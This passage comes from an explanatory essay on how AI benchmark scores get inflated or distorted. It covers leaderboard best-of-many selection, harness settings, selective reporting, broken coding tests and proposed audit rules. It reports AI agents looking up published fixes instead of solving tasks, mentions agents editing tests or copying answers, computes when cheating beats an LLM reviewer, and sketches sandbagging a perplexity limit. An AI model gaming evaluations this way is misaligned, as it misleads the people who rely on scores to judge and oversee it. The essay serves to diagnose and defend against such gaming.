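A 19-point lead therefore means a 52.7% chance of winning. No user would notice the difference, but it can change the order of models that are only a few points apart.

The size of the real effect is disputed. According to LMArena, the organisation behind the site, Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from 20 versions. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that this number depends entirely on the variance they assumed. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

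Both figures are possible. A gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies that scores vary by about 5 points, which is plausible for sampling noise. A gain of 100 points from 20 versions implies that they vary by about 54 points, which is too much to be chance with thousands of votes, so the versions would have to differ in how much voters like them.

LMArena's reply is weaker on that possibility. LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is useful. But suppose the true Arena strengths of 20 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 10. The top scorer would appear about 42 points above average, and about 33 of those points would remain after any number of new votes. Those 33 points could come from better answers or from answers that appeal to voters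 for other reasons, and more votes from the same public wouldn't show which.

The case of Llama 4 Maverick suggests that the second possibility is real. The model ranked second on the Arena in April 2025, which puzzled users who had found it worse than some lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article, reports that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it gave users. Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the quality of such votes, shows the entered version answering "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of the time.

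LMArena answered the charge of cherry-picking by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this answer disappointing. He points out that a company that can enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best still has a strong incentive to game the ranking, and the public never learns how the others did.

On fairness, LMArena says that any provider may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it helped the AI company Cohere test nine in early 2025. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. Singh and colleagues' complaint that the site favoured closed models depends partly on how models are labelled. LMArena says open models took part in 40.9% of comparisons, while Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

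LMArena did promise that when a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, the winner's score will stay "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. But if the site pools old and new votes, an 11-point bias from 3,000 votes would still be 11 × 3,000/5,000 = 6.6 points when the label is removed. Discarding the votes used to pick the winner would immediately remove the bias caused by noise.

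### The setup around the model

An AI agent's score also depends on the software around the model, often called a harness. The harness controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. It can make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation in which agents play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal.

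The foundation uses two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The table combines figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
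| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2, presumably from an adapter run. If so, Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the standard setup but trails it by 2 with adapters.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI had argued that the official setup handicapped its models. It explained that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI uses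 the same two settings in its own products.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as the settings and cost are clearly reported, but ruled out setups built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. An earlier test shows why he excluded such setups. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built setup scored 97.1% on a game the setup's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

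By Chollet's standard, GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% isn't gaming. It is probably closer than 70.3% to what customers get, since they can use the same settings. But comparing scores from different setups is misleading. After GPT-6 Astra's launch, many outlets compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its coverage did so too. The gain was still very large under the standard setup, but it was 55 points instead of 92.

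### Choosing what to report

Launch posts often mix setups in the same way. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in one week of September 2026. Many of the figures for rival models came from the rivals' own posts or from public leaderboards, and some didn't match. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score, but the comparison becomes biased when a company tunes the setup for its new model and uses older or less careful runs for its competitors.

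A company also chooses which test results to publish. If two equally good models take 20 tests, each will lead on about ten by chance, so either company can publish about ten charts that all show its own model winning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 as "somewhat selected", as such charts always are, and notes that some include only OpenAI's models. The post also links to the full results, which makes the selection much less harmful.

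An index that combines several tests limits this kind of choice, but its weights show a team where effort pays best. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives equal weight to three tests of different sizes:

| Test | Tasks | Index points for one more task solved |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | up to 0.25 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | 0.27 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | 0.51 |

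One more solved task on Terminal-Bench raises the index about twice as much as one on either of the other two tests. Terminal-Bench's tasks and reference solutions are also public, whereas FrontierCode's tasks are not, so the tasks that raise the index most are among the easiest to study. There is no evidence that any company has exploited this. Weighting every task equally would remove the incentive to favor Terminal-Bench, but it would make the index depend on how many tasks each test contains. A simpler precaution is to publish the three scores separately, as Artificial Analysis does, so that readers can see when a gain comes from one test.

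### Two coding tests that wore out

SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real problems in open-source software and checks the result with each project's own tests. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 and withdrew its support on 23 February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) summarises OpenAI's three reasons. Some tests rejected correct solutions over details the task never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function. Others checked for behaviour the task hadn't asked for. And because the tasks were public, a high score could reflect memory instead of skill.

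OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted that advice five months later, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Automated screening flagged suspicious tasks, AI agents examined them and engineers reviewed them. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would have scored only about 70%, so the leading models must have been passing some broken tasks.

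Cursor, a coding software company, found another problem with the same test. Its auditing agent concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the published fix in 63% of its successful attempts, or about 55% of all its attempts. When Cursor hid each project's later history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's drop of only 14 points suggests that it could have solved about three-quarters of the tasks it had looked up without the published fix.

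Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published the result of its audit but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks. Companies also kept quoting scores they knew to be doubtful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 launch post reported a SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

### A score limit for whole laboratories

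In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a gate on a much larger scale, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how capable their models may become. The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability of each actual next token)

A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that the measure is easy to game and would redirect training.

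Unlike a leaderboard entrant, a company near the limit gains by making its model look worse, which is easy to do. Suppose a developer halves every probability the model assigns and spreads the other half evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Perplexity almost doubles, but the tokens keep the same ranking, so a model that always picks the most likely one writes the same text. An inspector would catch this crude trick by examining the model, but not from the reported perplexity alone.

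Kaplan's point about training is harder to answer. A company at the limit could stop improving prediction and put its effort into reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Better software around the model can do the same. The adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points without changing the model, so the perplexity didn't change either. Perplexity might still be useful as one measure among several, but a limit based only on perplexity would leave open the most attractive ways around it.

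### Rules for running a shared test

The obvious remedy for best-of-many inflation is to limit the number of entries. Singh and colleagues suggest that each company should have at most three versions in private testing at a time. With a standard error of 10 points, that cuts the inflation from about 19 points with 20 versions to 8.5 with three. Most of the inflation comes from the first few entries, so evaluators also need to retest the winner on fresh questions or votes and report only that result. The cap also has to cover a whole release cycle, because otherwise a company could test three new versions every week.

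Singh and colleagues also want every score published, including those of private versions, with no option to withdraw any. A reader who sees that the best version beat 19 others from the same company by a few points can judge how much of its lead is luck. Companies may resist publishing the scores of unfinished models, but an anonymous label such as "version 7 of 20" would be enough.

ARC Prize's testing policy partly does this. When ARC Prize tests a model before release, it publishes the score within 30 days of the release, and sponsors can't delay publication. It also tells companies that its evaluations are "not a development tool", so they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. But the policy doesn't require ARC Prize to publish the score of a version that is never released.

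Hidden tasks protect a test only for a while, because the organiser usually has to send them to the company's servers to run the model. ARC Prize requires companies not to retain the tasks and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also compares scores on public and hidden tasks, because a system tuned to the public tasks will tend to do worse on the hidden ones. For ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are about equally difficult, it accepts an outside submission only if the two scores are within 3 percentage points of each other. If the hidden tasks leak, scores on them rise too, so ARC Prize also tracks the gap over time and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of exposure.

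A fixed setup should specify the tools, memory, spending limit, number of attempts and internet access. NIST warns that agents with internet access may find the solutions to a public benchmark on sites that host it. If customers would use different settings, publishing a second, clearly labelled result is better than arguing about which settings are correct. The organiser has to follow its own limits too. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, but its published costs for GPT-6 Astra were about $26,000 and $19,000, and the policy includes no explanation for the exception.

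Some runs will still involve cheating. Artificial Analysis gives a score of zero to any attempt that edits the tests, copies the reference solution or takes the answer from the internet. Agents may install software and read documentation. An agent that searches for the solution and finds nothing is not penalized if it then works out the answer itself. A language model reviews every passing attempt on Terminal-Bench, and Artificial Analysis publishes the reviewer's full instructions.

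A zero is a weak deterrent, though, because it is also the score for an honest failure. Suppose an agent would solve a task honestly with probability p, and the reviewer catches cheating with probability q. Cheating raises the expected score whenever

1 − q > p

If the agent has a 10% chance of solving the task honestly, the reviewer has to catch more than 90% of cheating to remove its advantage. Artificial Analysis is therefore right to publish the share of attempts that lost their points for cheating, since a high share can embarrass a company even if cheating didn't lower its score. ARC Prize can go further by removing results, announcing the removal, and banning the company.

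Reviewers also make mistakes. If one wrongly flags 2% of honest passes, a system that passes 80% of its tasks loses 1.6 points, enough to change its rank when scores are close. Terminal-Bench lets teams challenge the reviewer's findings and plans to release the reviewer's code so teams can check their runs before submitting them.

Ganhotra proposes attaching an audit trail to every published score. It would state who checked the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and how the organiser guards against leaks. It would also give a separate score on any cleaner subset. The trail is much more useful if the answers are saved too. When Terminal-Bench's developers corrected the checking programs in version 4.1, Artificial Analysis could re-mark saved attempts without running the agents again.

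The record should also include changes to the rubric. Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of the 1,306 criteria in its version of SWE-Atlas to make verdicts more consistent, then published the new set and recorded the change in its version history. Version numbers matter because quite different tests can share a name. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes three nested sets with up to 150 tasks, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists two sets, and version 2.0 has 132 tasks.

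### What to keep secret

Some of these rules conflict. Hiding tasks prevents a team from tuning its system to them, but also from objecting to unfair ones. SWE-bench's requirements for particular function names were so unfair because the tests were hidden, and outsiders could investigate those requirements only because the benchmark was public. People whose product or job depends on a score have a reasonable claim to know how the organiser calculates it.

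The organiser can ease this conflict by publishing the scoring formula, the weights, the judge's instructions, the kinds of fault that lose points and a few worked examples, while keeping the current questions and their specific criteria private. Independent reviewers can inspect the private part. ARC Prize, for example, has three outside academics who review its methods, though they don't check individual results. When the organiser retires a set of questions, it can publish all of them with every verdict, so that teams can at least find past mistakes. If a score decides something serious, such as whether a hospital may use a system, the team should also be able to have an outside expert re-mark its failures against the hidden criteria.

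Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent tuning if the model's developers can still see it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal "Expert-SWE" benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The developers could study that benchmark as much as they liked, but customers and competitors couldn't see its contents.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, thinks they are worth running even though they fail quickly. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired, and that they have driven progress despite their flaws. Two examples in the article support the point about progress. In 1987 a US government benchmark for speech recognition showed that the AI of the day couldn't beat simple statistical methods, and in 2012 the image test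 ImageNet showed that neural networks had overtaken rival methods. Both results changed where researchers and funders put their effort.

Cursor's experiment is modest evidence that repairing a test can help. Blocking access to the published answers lowered both models' scores but did not change their ranking. The gap between them widened from 12 points to 19, so the repaired test distinguished the models better.

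Repair takes a lot of work, however. Cognition reports spending about 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. For the original 150 tasks, that comes to 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's full-time work. If other tests stop being useful as quickly as SWE-Bench Pro did, organisers will have to find that much expert time about once a year.
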